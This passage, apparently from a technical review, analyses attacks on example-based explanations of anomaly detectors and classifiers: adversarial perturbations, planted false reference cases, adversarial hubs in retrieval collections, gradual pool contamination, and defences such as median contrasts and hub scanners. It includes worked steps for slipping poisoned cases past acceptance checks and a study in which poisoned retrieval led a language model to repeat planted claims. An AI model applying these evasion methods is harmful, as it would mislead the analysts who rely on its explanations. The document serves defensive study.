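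A generated counterfactual doesn't have to be a stored case, so it could in principle move smoothly. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that this is impossible in general. They call an explanation recourse sensitive if it points in a direction that would get the user a good enough result, whenever the user can reach one. Robust means continuous here, so that a tiny change in the case can't produce a large change in the explanation. Their theorem assumes that:

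- the user can move at most a fixed Euclidean distance, either freely, or in a limited number of features, or in permitted directions;
- the benefit depends only on the model's output before and after the move;
- there is an output from which some other output would be good enough, but staying put would not;
- the space of cases contains a straight segment longer than the user's maximum move, and the user is allowed to move along it.

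Under these assumptions, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The theorem doesn't show that this holds for every model, but the assumptions are mild, and an anomaly score meets them if the user's goal is to get below the threshold.

A sensor with two normal modes, at 15 and 25 degrees, illustrates the proof. Suppose that readings within 3 degrees of either mode are normal, and that the operator can change the reading by at most 2.5 degrees. The operator can then correct a reading of 19 degrees only by lowering it, and a reading of 21 only by raising it. A continuous explanation that is negative at 19 and positive at 21 must be zero somewhere in between. At that point the recommended change is zero, although either direction would work between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees.

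The exception is when the set of acceptable cases is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members. The closest counterfactual is then always unique and moves continuously as the flagged case changes. Fokkema and colleagues prove this for classifiers, and it should also hold for a detector with one compact normal mode. The condition fails when there are several separate modes, and Sipple chose nearest references because of such modes.

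Fokkema and colleagues argue that the problem affects more than a few unlucky cases, even though the points with two equally close counterfactuals have zero volume in the setting of that exception. Each such point, they note, has a neighbourhood of cases from which a short move gives a very different explanation. Their objection is even stronger when an attacker is deliberately looking for these points.

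### From a hoped-for defence to an attack

Nearest neighbours once looked like a way to make neural networks safer. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) compared an input with training examples at each layer of a network. The nearest examples served as an explanation of the network's prediction, and disagreement among their labels served as a warning that the prediction had little support.

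Sitawarin and Wagner broke Papernot and McDaniel's method a year later, on handwritten digits. A training image either is or isn't one of the k neighbours, so there is no useful gradient for an attack to follow. They replaced this yes-or-no condition with a smooth function of distance and altered each image to bring it closer to 75 training images of a wrong class. With no pixel changing by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell from 98.83% to 17.44%. The attack that Papernot and McDaniel had tried left it at 88.91%.

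In one example, all 20 neighbours shown for an unaltered six were sixes. After the attack, most were fives, except at the first layer. The attack also changed the verdict, so it affected the classifier as well as its explanation. But the same search can move a case towards chosen references, and an extra penalty can keep the verdict unchanged.

The built-in warning is a credibility score, and rejecting every image that scored below 0.1 still let through 28% of the successful attack images. It also lowered accuracy on clean images to 91.15%. Sitawarin and Wagner hadn't tried to raise the credibility of the attack images, so an attacker who did would probably get more of them through.

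### Different examples with the same label

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tried to change the explanation of a prediction without changing the predicted label. One of the methods they attacked explains a prediction by its most influential training examples. An example's influence estimates how much the model's loss on the case would change if that example had more or less weight in training. The most influential examples needn't be the nearest ones, but as with a nearest-neighbour explanation, the user sees a few stored cases offered as the reason for the prediction.

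In one experiment, researchers retrained the last layer of an image network on 1,000 photographs to tell roses from sunflowers, with 97.5% validation accuracy. They then altered each of 200 test images with a single gradient step that lowered the influence of its three most influential training images. With a perturbation of size 8, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, an average of only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five. In one case, the network's confidence that the image showed a sunflower increased, while the most influential training images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

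After random noise of size about 10, the old and new influence scores still had a rank correlation of 0.8, whereas after the attack they were essentially uncorrelated. A method that passes a random-noise test may therefore still fail against an attacker who chooses the noise.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the explanation can change while the label stays the same because, in a complex network, the direction that most changes the explanation can be nearly at right angles to the one that most changes the prediction. In a very simple model the two directions coincide, so an attacker would find it harder to change one without the other. A distance-based detector is also simple, but an attacker can move a flagged case that is far above the threshold some way in any direction before the verdict changes.

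Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, tested how much a prediction depends on the neighbours displayed to explain it. For each of 500 test images, they left the image unchanged, removed its k nearest neighbours from the training set, retrained the network from scratch, and checked whether the predicted label changed. They measured nearness in the network's last layer, where the nearest neighbour's label matched the network's prediction for 99.8% of handwritten digits and 88.1% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

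Removing 1 to 20 neighbours changed 0.6% to 1% of the labels for digits and 19% to 23% for photographs. A smaller test with influential examples gave similar figures of 0% for digits and 19% to 23% for photographs. The result for digits suggests that the network would usually have assigned the same label without the neighbours shown.

The result for photographs is harder to interpret. Removing one neighbour changed 21.2% of the labels and removing 20 changed 19.5%, so much of the effect may come from retraining itself. Retraining the model with nothing removed would have shown whether it does. Either way, the finding doesn't apply to a detector that scores a case by its distance to the nearest stored case, because the reference determines that score.

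### Prototype networks

Some networks learn a set of prototypes and classify an input by its similarity to them. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash, 2019) shows that the explanation is less stable than the verdict in such networks, even though the comparison is part of the decision. The attack, on a digit classifier with 15 prototypes, pushed an image away from the prototypes of its own digit and towards the others, with a penalty for changing the label. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3, which is large enough to see if pixels run from 0 to 1.

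One image of a 2 was originally 0.23 from the nearest prototype, also a 2. After the attack, the nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94, and the nearest 2 was at 1.12. The model still classified the image as a 2 because its last layer weighs the distances to all 15 prototypes, while a person looks at the closest one. In four of the five examples that Zheng and colleagues print, the nearest prototype after the attack was the wrong digit. In the fifth, an image of a 7, it was still a 7. Over the whole test set, the attacked images were about as far from their own digit's prototypes as from those of the closest other digit. These results are good evidence that the attack works, but Zheng and colleagues don't give the share of images whose nearest prototype changed.

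They also attacked a second design, whose explanations were supposed to be robust. Its training keeps the weights on its concepts stable but not the concepts themselves, and a slightly altered 9 produced concepts close to those of a 2.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, measured the success rate of an attack on ProtoPNet, a network that recognises bird species by matching parts of a photograph to prototype parts from training images. The attack altered the photograph to change where the network found a prototype. In their main example, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head in the clean photograph, but to its stomach after the attack. No pixel changed by more than 8 on a scale of 255, and the classification remained correct.

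On 200 correctly classified photographs, the attack succeeded for 99.5% with one network and 93.0% with another. The criterion was lenient, because the attacker could try five prototypes for each photograph and needed to move only one. The prototype also stayed the same, so after an analogous attack, an anomaly explanation would show the right normal example but compare it with the wrong part of the case.

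In their other experiment, which needed no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when data come from different sources. They then removed the compression from test photographs of those species. A person would hardly see the difference, but similarity to the prototypes that had matched best fell sharply, and other prototypes replaced them. Accuracy also fell from 80–82% to 45–50%. The networks had learned to use compression as a clue to the species, and the explanations did not reveal this.

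### Counterfactuals under noise

*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues, 2021) defines the instability of a counterfactual as the expected distance between the counterfactual of the original case and that of a randomly perturbed copy. The paper proves that if the perturbation is no larger than ε, the closest counterfactual moves by at most 2ε plus twice the distance from the original case to its counterfactual. The bound is loose, but it is worrying for anomaly detection because the counterfactual could jump further when the case lies further from the normal region.

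The small detector with the added case at (8, −6) comes fairly close to this bound. Before the flagged case shifts by 0.82, its closest counterfactual is (5.70, 1.12) and the contrast is (2.30, −0.12). Just past the border, the closest counterfactual is about (8.28, −2.51) and the contrast is (0.23, 2.87). The counterfactual has moved by 4.5, and the bound allows 6.3. Generating the reference by optimisation therefore does not protect against the switch.

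Artelt and colleagues also prove that, for a linear classifier with d features and random noise of variance 1 in each, the expected squared movement of the counterfactual is d − 1. They call this a curse of dimensionality, but the noise moves the case itself slightly more, by an expected squared distance of d. The contrast between the case and its counterfactual changes only by the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary, which has an expected square of 1. The displayed explanation is therefore quite stable when the boundary is linear, and the danger comes from curved boundaries and separate normal regions.

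One proposal is to replace the closest counterfactual with the closest plausible one, which must also lie where data of the desired class are dense. In tests on three datasets with three kinds of classifier, random noise moved the plausible counterfactuals less in every comparison. The reduction was 74% to 83% on a dataset of wines, but only 9% to 14% on handwritten digits and 4% to 8% on breast cancer data. Requiring density also can't prevent the counterfactual from jumping between two dense regions, and none of these tests used perturbations that an attacker had optimised.

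Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, study the related problem of what happens if circumstances set a person back after they have received counterfactual advice. Searching for counterfactuals that leave room for such setbacks makes it much easier to recover from them. This helps a loan applicant whose plans go wrong, but it doesn't stop two similar applicants from getting very different advice.

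### Reporting the switching distance

If jumps are unavoidable, the display can at least warn of them. Next to the reference (2.2, 1.3), it could show that a shift of 0.82 would make (8, −6) the nearest normal case. An analyst would then know that the "traffic" reading depends on a difference smaller than one standard deviation.

Because many switches are harmless, it is often better to report the distance to the nearest other group of references than the smallest switching distance over the whole pool. The references can be grouped by normal mode or by the diagnosis they suggest. Wang and colleagues give a lower bound for classes that takes little compute, and the calculation works for any grouping. It finds, for each reference in another group, the largest switching distance to that reference from any member of the current group. The smallest of these values is the lower bound, so no shorter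 shift can bring up a reference from another group.

The warning means that an intruder has to change the account more to avoid suspicion. An account that has only just crossed the border has a switching distance near zero, which looks suspicious. To make the account appear as stable as the original, the intruder has to move it 0.82 beyond the border, which doubles the total shift to 1.64. But innocent cases also lie near borders, so a small distance isn't proof of tampering.

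The formula also requires ordinary Euclidean distance. If a network first converts each case into an internal representation, the formula gives a distance in that representation. It gives a guarantee for the original features only if there is a known limit L on how much the network can stretch distances. Changes to those features smaller than the switching distance divided by L then cannot switch the reference, but this bound may be too small to be useful.

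### Showing several diverse references

Fokkema and colleagues suggest that an explanation could give many or all of the directions that lead to a good result, rather than one. Such a set can change gradually where a single direction would have to change abruptly. They offer this as a preliminary idea and didn't test it.

The references have to be diverse for this to work. The three nearest normal cases to (8, 1) are the original three, which all give the same explanation and don't include (8, −6). Choosing the nearest case from each normal mode gives (2.2, 1.3) and (8, −6), with contrasts of (5.8, −0.3) and (0, 7). After the smallest shift, the display still contains both references and only their order changes, so the attacker can no longer hide the traffic explanation. Sipple and Youssef already cluster the normal data before sampling, so their method would need only a small change.

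This is probably the best of these defences for a detector with a few known modes, but the analyst now sees two explanations for every alarm, even when nobody has tampered with the case, and has to decide between them. If there are more modes than fit on the screen, the system needs a rule for which to show, and small changes to a case near that rule's boundaries can again switch the explanations shown.

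### Averaging over noisy copies

Another option is to add random noise to the case many times, find the nearest reference for each copy, and average these references. With noise of one standard deviation per feature, (8, −6) would be the nearest reference for about 21% of the copies of (8, 1). The averaged reference is about (3.4, −0.2), and the contrast is (4.6, 1.2). As the account moves towards the border, that share rises smoothly to 50%, so the averaged reference doesn't jump.

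The noise gives modest protection. In the direction of the smallest shift, the intruder now has to move the account by about 1.00 rather than 0.82 to make login time the larger entry. More noise would smooth the change further, but it would also make the explanations of quite different cases more similar.

The average also creates a new problem, because at the border the detector would flag this "normal" reference as an anomaly. The average lies at (5.1, −2.35) there, halfway between two normal modes, and has an anomaly score of 4.66.

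Fokkema and colleagues found a similar failure in SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of the input. The result is always continuous, but for the function x² it is zero at x = 0. A user who wants a higher output gets no advice there, although moving in either direction would help.

### Adversarial training and newer designs

Adversarial training adds perturbed inputs to the training data so that a network learns to resist them. Hoffmann and colleagues tried it on their bird classifiers, with a method designed to protect the classification rather than the explanation:

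| Network | Attack success, standard training | Attack success, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.5% | 34.0% | 75.8% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.0% | 27.0% | 79.6% | 58.8% |

The attack still worked on more than a quarter of the photographs, and the networks lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy. A security team is unlikely to accept a similar loss in a detector in exchange for more stable explanations. The method can't be applied to the small detector, which only measures distances to stored cases and has nothing to train.

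In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) build some of the protection into the network. Their system, XSEC, compares selected features of a file, website or network connection with learned prototypes, and limits how much its internal representation can change under a small perturbation. XSEC averaged 97.33% accuracy over five tasks, including intrusion and malware classification, so any loss of accuracy from this design was small.

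However, the reported stability of 1.0 means only that two runs on the same input selected the same ten features, which any deterministic method achieves. Shreekumar and colleagues didn't measure how the explanation changes when the input does. XSEC builds each explanation from the few best-matching prototypes of the predicted class. Even if the similarity scores change smoothly, the features in the explanation can change abruptly when one prototype replaces another in this set.

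Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose withholding an explanation when the model has seen too little similar data to be reliable. Otherwise, their method shows feature importance scores where the classes are well separated, and the nearest training case with another label where they overlap. They measured how stable the feature importance scores were under small perturbations, but for the nearest cases they measured only the distance from the input.

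Withholding explanations is sensible for a classifier but awkward for an anomaly detector, whose flagged cases are by definition unlike most of the data. A strict rule would remove explanations from the alarms where they are most useful. It would also let an intruder suppress an alarm's explanation by moving the case a little further from the normal data.

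## Inserting false cases into the reference pool

An attacker who supplies data can add a stored case near the flagged case without changing the flagged case itself. Suppose (7.5, −3) enters the small detector's original pool unchecked. It lies 4.03 from the flagged account at (8, 1), closer than the previous reference, (2.2, 1.3), at 5.81, so it becomes the new reference. The account's score falls to 4.03, still above the threshold of 3.5, so the detector still flags it. But the contrast changes from (5.8, −0.3) to (0.5, 4), which leads an analyst who should be looking into traffic to investigate the late login instead.

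An intruder who controls a second account could produce such a case by having that account send a lot of data very early in the day until its record enters the pool. Any case at a distance between 3.5 and 5.81 from the flagged account replaces the reference without clearing the alarm, so the position doesn't have to be exact. This ring makes up 64% of the disc within 5.81 of the account. With ten features instead of two and the same distances, the shell makes up 99.4% of the ball, so having to keep the alarm on hardly restricts the attacker.

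This insertion is easy to catch by checking new cases. The false case lies 6.80 from the nearest original case, so the detector would flag it more strongly than the account it is meant to disguise. If only cases below the threshold could enter the pool, no single insertion could make login time the larger entry for (8, 1), although a supplier may get past such a check by adding cases in several steps.

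The false case also makes nearby accounts appear normal. An account at (8, −1), which scored 6.24 before, now scores 2.06 and raises no alarm. Such missed alarms might lead somebody to inspect the pool, but they don't occur when a separate model produces the verdicts and the pool is used only for explanations.

### One false case for many alarms

The same insertion changes other explanations. A flagged account at (11.5, −3) previously had the contrast (9.3, −4.3), in which both features were clearly unusual. Its reference is now (7.5, −3) and its contrast is (4, 0), so the explanation no longer includes login time. An attacker might therefore look for the position where an inserted case would replace the reference of as many flagged cases as possible.

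*Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld, 2023) studies this problem for classifiers. The attacker knows all the training data and wants the classifier to give a certain label to a list of target cases. The attacker may add b points that carry this label. Each target has a ball around it that reaches to its nearest stored case. If the classifier uses one neighbour, a new point inside the ball determines the target's label, because it becomes the target's nearest neighbour. The best single insertion is therefore a point that lies in the most balls.

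When a detector scores by distance, the radius of the ball is the anomaly score, so the most anomalous cases are the easiest to give a false reference. To keep the alarm on, the attacker only has to place the false case farther from the anomaly than the threshold distance.

Vartanian and colleagues prove that finding the best position is NP-hard even with one neighbour and one added point. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof starts from another hard problem, finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two joined by an edge. Each vertex and each edge gets a ball. The balls of two joined vertices and the ball of their edge overlap in pairs, but no point lies in all three. Each edge ball is counted many times, so the point in the largest number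 of balls lies in every edge ball. The vertices whose balls contain that point form the largest set with no two joined.

This gives a defender very little protection. An attacker with only one flagged case to disguise has to hit only one ball, which takes no search. The proof also requires the number of dimensions to grow with the graph. With few features, an exact search can be practical. Vartanian and colleagues cite an algorithm from research on positioning new products in a market. Its running time is of order nᵈ⁺¹ for n points and d features. An attacker with many targets can also settle for a good position instead of the best one.

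The paper's own attack is greedy: it adds the best single point it can find, then the best second point given the first, and so on. With one neighbour, this reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if each step is optimal. With k neighbours, that guaranteed share is divided by k/2, rounded up to a whole number. Finding the best point at each step is itself hard, so the program looks for pairs of overlapping balls, then triples and larger groups, and returns the best point it has found when time runs out.

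Vartanian and colleagues could compute the best single insertion on small synthetic datasets. It changed about 27% of the target labels when the data had 2 features, 53% with 8 and all of them with 32. They then attacked one-neighbour classifiers on handwritten digits (784 features) and on sensor recordings of human activities (561 features). Each attacker had 50 targets and one minute of computing per insertion on a 128-core machine. Ten insertions changed the labels of more than half the targets on both datasets, although the classifiers stored 10,000 and 6,000 cases respectively.

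When a classifier uses only one neighbour, an inserted point can change a label only by becoming the nearest case. Each changed label therefore also indicates a replaced reference, which makes the results unusually direct evidence for an experiment on classifiers. The experiment assumes that the attacker can see the whole pool, which someone who supplies only a few cases usually can't.

Vartanian and colleagues tested dimensionality reduction as a defence, using principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which the data vary most. Reducing the digits to 32 dimensions lowered the attacker's success by 26% for one insertion and 12% for twenty, while the error rate barely changed, rising from 10.2% to 10.3%. On the activity data, success fell by only 8% to 11%, and the error rate rose from 8.7% to 11.1%. The defence can also make explanations worse, because two cases that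 are close in the reduced space can differ in something the reduction has removed, and the nearest reference may then be a poor comparison.

### Hubs

Extra dimensions help the attacker greatly because a case at the centre of the data is then closer to most of the other cases than they are to each other. If the d features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, a typical case lies about √d from the centre, while two typical cases lie about √(2d) apart.

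Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, found a similar effect in real data. They counted how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. As the number of dimensions rises, these counts become more skewed, and a few points, called hubs, become neighbours of a great many others. This matters for images and text because systems usually compare them through embeddings, which are lists of hundreds of numbers that a neural network computes for each item so that similar items get similar lists.

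Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, deliberately made hubs in retrieval systems, which search a collection for the items closest to a user's query. They changed each pixel of an ordinary image by at most 16 on a scale of 255, moving the image's embedding towards the average embedding of 100 sample queries. When they added the image to a collection of 5,000 and searched with 25,000 captions, it was the top result for 21,136 of them, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub.

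Much of this success depends on searching for images with text. The network places captions and images in somewhat separate parts of the space, so even a caption and its own image had an average similarity of only 0.311, where 1 would be a perfect match. An image aligned with the centre of the captions had an average similarity of 0.392 to captions in general, so it often ranked above the correct image.

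The reference for an anomalous image is another image, so Zhang and colleagues' image-to-image results are more relevant here, and these are much weaker. Their collection held 200 bird photographs. With the two most accurate networks, the hub was the top result for only 4.1% and 5.5% of queries, but it was in the top ten for 90.7% and 87.7%. When they attacked a demonstration system from Pinecone, a vector database company, without access to the network, the hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%. A single displayed reference would therefore usually be genuine, but a longer list would often include the hub. However, ten results are 5% of such a small collection, and a larger one would contain more genuine images to compete with the hub.

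Hubs are also poorly suited to attacking detectors that score cases by their distance to the pool. A hub close to many flagged cases lowers all their scores, which may stop the alarms instead of changing their explanations. The attack is better suited to systems that use the pool only for explanations. The attacker would also need samples of the cases that will be flagged, which are rarer and more varied than captions.

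There is some evidence that natural hubs affect explanations, at least for classifiers. *RelatIF* (2020) examines influence functions, the kind of explanation by training examples that Ghorbani and colleagues attacked. In its illustration, one outlier is the most influential example for a whole region of inputs, and only five other examples are ever the most influential elsewhere. The paper's own method shrinks the outlier's region and divides the remaining inputs among 65 examples. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) reports that several methods return the same unusual training images for many inputs, although these images explain little about them. It also reports that suppressing these images can make the explanations less correct.

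Nobody planted those examples. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) notes that poisoning research has mostly concerned model behaviour, although an attacker may also want to manipulate explanations. The experiments on planted hubs also concern behaviour, since they measure search results and, in some cases, the answers that a language model bases on them.

### Detecting hubs

A planted hub can be detected because it appears too often in search results. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner that runs many sample queries against a collection and records how often each item is among the top results. An item's hub score is its rate minus the median rate, divided by the median absolute deviation. Medians are sensible here because a few extreme hubs would inflate the mean and standard deviation, which would make those hubs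 look less unusual.

The scanner combines this score with other signals. It sorts the queries into clusters and checks how evenly an item's appearances are spread over them:

spread = −Σ p_c log p_c / log C,

where C is the number of clusters and p_c is the share of the item's appearances that come from cluster c. The value is 0 if all of them come from one cluster and 1 if they are evenly spread. General hubs averaged 0.92. The scanner also adds a little noise to the queries and checks whether an item keeps appearing.

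Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 images. The ten most suspicious items (0.2% of the collection) included nine of the hubs, and the top twenty included all ten. In a collection of financial texts, the five planted hubs were the five most suspicious items. On one of the image collections, a simpler version using only the hub score and the spread ranked all ten hubs in its top ten, so the extra signals don't always help. A scan of a million web passages with no planted hubs gave no score above 10, while planted hubs scored 13 to 17, so a security team could review the alerts without much trouble.

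The scanner did much worse on hubs aimed at one topic, whose average spread was only 0.06. Habler and colleagues planted ten such hubs alongside fifteen harmless general hubs, and the harmless ones filled the whole alert list. They found all ten when they repeated the scan using only queries from the targeted topic. This works if the defender thinks to scan the right topic.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a defence that lowers the similarity scores of items retrieved too often by a bank of typical queries. It reduced the share of queries for which the general hub ranked first from 85.1% to zero. But hubs aimed at one cluster of related captions still ranked first for 95.3% of those captions, compared with 100% without the defence. The equivalent in anomaly detection would be a false reference for one kind of alarm, such as all faults of one type of pump, which would be more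 useful to an attacker than a general hub.

A new hub can do harm before a scan of the collection finds it. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, check each document before it enters the collection. They compute the share of a fixed set of test queries for which the document would be among the top results, and quarantine it if that share is above a limit. With the limit set so that about 1% of ordinary documents fail, the check stopped every hub in their main tests, and 91% on average when the attacker had to write the hub as actual text.

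It also stopped 86% of the natural hubs. Pathak and Sharma conclude that the score can't separate natural hubs from planted ones and that someone has to check where the document came from. This could be a serious problem for a reference pool, where a natural hub may be a very typical normal case and therefore a good reference.

None of these checks would find the false case in the small detector. (7.5, −3) isn't the nearest neighbour of any other stored case, so its hub score is zero when the stored cases serve as test queries. Flagged cases lie in regions with little normal data, which a check that uses normal cases as queries doesn't cover. Past alarms would make better test queries, but they help only if the next alarm resembles them.

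### Insertions aimed at one case

In a later paper, *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) show that their own check does little against an attacker who targets a single query. Documents relevant only to that query don't look like hubs, so each one passes. In a collection of 100,000 documents, ten such documents took an average of 9.9 of the ten places in the results. When a language model answered from these results, it repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targeted queries.

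Checking the new documents as a group helped only partly, because groups of similar documents also arrive for legitimate reasons. Pathak and Sharma prove a limit for every check that uses only the new documents and a fixed set of test queries. The share of attacks such a check catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of malicious and legitimate groups. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap.

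The proof is short and certainly right, but it matters in practice only if the distance is small. To test this, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier to distinguish attacks from legitimate groups of documents. It separated attacks perfectly from groups of ordinary documents. When the legitimate groups were on niche topics in the same sparsely covered regions as the attacks, it did no better than chance, catching 4.2% of attacks while rejecting 3.8% of legitimate groups. This is decent evidence that the distance is small in this comparison, though a better classifier might still find a difference. Pathak and Sharma constructed the niche groups by moving real ones into those regions, so the result also depends on how often such groups arrive in practice.

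Genuine cases probably also form clusters in regions of the reference pool that were empty before, for example when a company introduces a new backup schedule. A planted cluster would look much the same. The pool's maintainers can tell the two apart only if they know who supplied the cases and whether the schedule exists.

Pathak and Sharma did better with a check at search time. It looks for results that consist mostly of recent documents that almost no other query retrieves, and it caught all the attacks with 1% false alarms. They point out that an attacker could wait until the documents are no longer recent. Rare retrieval is also a weaker signal for anomalies, because flagged cases differ from one another and a genuine reference may serve only one of them. The age and source of a reference are still worth displaying next to the contrast. An analyst who sees that the "normal" case is three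 days old and comes from an account opened last week has good reason to look further.

### Certificates from several neighbours

When an explanation uses only one neighbour, a single inserted case can replace the whole explanation. With k neighbours, each added case can push at most one of the original k nearest out of the list, so e added cases displace at most e of them. This limit holds wherever the attacker puts the cases and however much the attacker knows.

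Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, use this count to guarantee predicted labels. Suppose the winning label has s₁ votes among the k neighbours and the runner-up has s₂. In the worst case, each poisoned example takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Leaving ties aside, the label is therefore safe as long as

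e < (s₁ − s₂) / 2.

If the vote is 9 to 2, an attacker cannot change the label by adding three examples, because the vote is then 6 to 5 at worst. The guarantee also covers examples that the attacker alters or removes.

The guarantees are strong on real data. In a related method, all examples within a fixed radius vote. When an attacker could poison 1,000 handwritten digits, its guaranteed accuracy was 22.9% and 40.8% higher than that of two leading defences. But for k nearest neighbours, Jia and colleagues let 5,000 neighbours vote in their standard setting. A smaller k improved accuracy when there was no attack but gave less protection against poisoning. No analyst can look at 5,000 references, so an explanation has to use a smaller k, which makes the guarantee much weaker. The fixed radius doesn't suit flagged cases either, because if the radius equals the threshold, a case flagged for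 its distance to the pool has no neighbours.

The certificate also does not guarantee anything about a contrast. Every case in a reference pool is labelled "normal", so the vote is unanimous even if every neighbour is false. The only part of the certificate that applies here is the count of displaced neighbours.

The count also requires a fixed k. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, point out that many systems choose k by testing which value predicts best on the stored data. Poisoned examples can then change k even if they are far from the case in question. In their illustration, a distant example changes k from 3 to 5, and the two additional neighbours reverse the vote. Li, Wang and Wang therefore call Jia and colleagues' approach unsound. The criticism is fair for systems that tune k, but setting k in advance avoids the problem.

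Li and colleagues also consider the reverse problem, in which up to n of the stored examples may already be false, and ask whether removing any such group would change the prediction. A quick calculation settles the easy cases. For the others, the program searches for a group whose removal does change the result, and reports it as evidence. With n = 150 on CIFAR-10, the program reached a definite answer for all test images, compared with 10% for Jia and colleagues' method, which can only confirm that a prediction is safe.

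The same question is easy to answer for a nearest reference. Removing (7.5, −3) brings back (2.2, 1.3) and the contrast (5.8, −0.3), so the "login time" explanation depends on one stored case. A display could report this for every alarm with very little computation. It would also warn when a rare but genuine normal mode has only one stored case, and the analyst would have to check that case's source.

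### The median contrast

The neighbours can also be combined into one contrast that a single false case can't control. After the insertion, the three nearest cases to (8, 1) are the false one and two of the originals:

| Reference | Distance | Traffic in contrast | Login time in contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7.5, −3) | 4.03 | 0.5 | 4 |
| (2.2, 1.3) | 5.81 | 5.8 | −0.3 |
| (2, 1) | 6.00 | 6 | 0 |
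| Median of each feature | | 5.8 | 0 |

The median contrast is (5.8, 0), so traffic is again the reason for the alarm. Before the insertion it was (6, 0), so the attacker changed it by only 0.2. Using the mean instead would have given (4.1, 1.2), which still points to traffic but makes login time look somewhat unusual.

This works whenever fewer than half of the k neighbours are false. The genuine ones are then in the majority, so the median of each feature always lies between the smallest and largest genuine values. In the example, these are 5.8 and 6 for traffic, and −0.3 and 0 for login time. The guarantee is much less useful if the genuine neighbours differ a lot, because the attacker can then move the median anywhere within a wide range.

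A second false case breaks the defence. If the attacker also inserts (7.6, −3.1), the three nearest cases are the two false ones and (2.2, 1.3), and the median contrast is (0.5, 4). In general, an attacker needs (k + 1)/2 insertions for an odd k. That isn't many for someone who can already add one, and Pathak and Sharma's attacker filled all ten places with about ten documents. A larger k requires more insertions, but if a normal mode has only a few stored cases, the list soon fills up with cases from other modes.

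Allowing only one neighbour per supplier is probably a better way to make the attack harder. With k = 5, the attacker would then have to control three suppliers, however many cases each adds. This limit requires reliable records of who supplied each case, and it fails if one person can open several accounts.

The median also has a drawback when nobody is attacking, because it may match no real case. In the example, it corresponds to a reference at (2.2, 1), with the traffic of one stored case and the login time of another. This combination is normal, and is the same one that NICE produced. But suppose the three nearest cases came from different normal modes, at (2, 1), (8, −6) and (14, 4). The contrasts would be (6, 0), (0, 7) and (−6, −3), and the median of each feature would be 0. The display would show no difference between the flagged account and normal behaviour, although the nearest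 normal case is 6 units away.

The system can catch this failure by scoring the median reference with the detector before displaying it. Here the median reference is (8, 1), the flagged account itself, which scores 6.00. If the score is above the threshold, the system should show the individual neighbours instead.

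## Gradual contamination of what a detector treats as normal

Normal behaviour changes when a company buys new machines or its staff change their hours, so many detectors keep updating their record of it. An obvious safeguard is to add only cases that the detector scores as normal, which for the small detector means a score of at most 3.5. This rule excludes (7.5, −3), the false case from the previous section.

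A supplier can get round the rule by adding (4.5, −1.4) first, which scores 3.47, just low enough to be accepted. Once that case is in the pool, (7.5, −3) scores only 3.40 and is accepted too. The account at (8, 1) is still flagged, and its explanation gives the same misleading contrast, (0.5, 4), as it did after the direct insertion.

The median contrast gives only partial protection. Two of the three nearest cases are now false, and the median contrast over all three is (3.5, 2.4). Traffic is still the larger entry, but login time looks very unusual too. Using five neighbours restores the median to (5.8, 0.2). But the supplier can now add any number of cases close to (7.5, −3), since each passes the rule. With (7.6, −3.1) and (7.4, −3.1) in the pool, the five-neighbour median becomes (0.6, 4).

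A stricter limit slows this down only in proportion. The minimum number of insertions is the distance to be covered divided by the limit, rounded up, so halving the limit to 1.75 raises the minimum from two to four. It is better to measure each new case against the original, vetted cases only. The point (7.5, −3) then remains 6.80 away however many cases the supplier inserts. The drawback is that the pool can't follow a genuine change by more than 3.5 until somebody vets new cases.

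### Moving the centre of the normal data

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how quickly a deliberate attack of this kind can progress. Their detector stores a window of n recent cases, computes their mean (the centroid), and flags a new case if it lies more than a radius r from the centroid. The attacker tries to change the detector's verdict on a planned intrusion by moving the centroid until the intrusion counts as normal. If an explanation also used the centroid as its reference, the difference it reported between a given case and the reference would change by exactly as much as the centroid moved.

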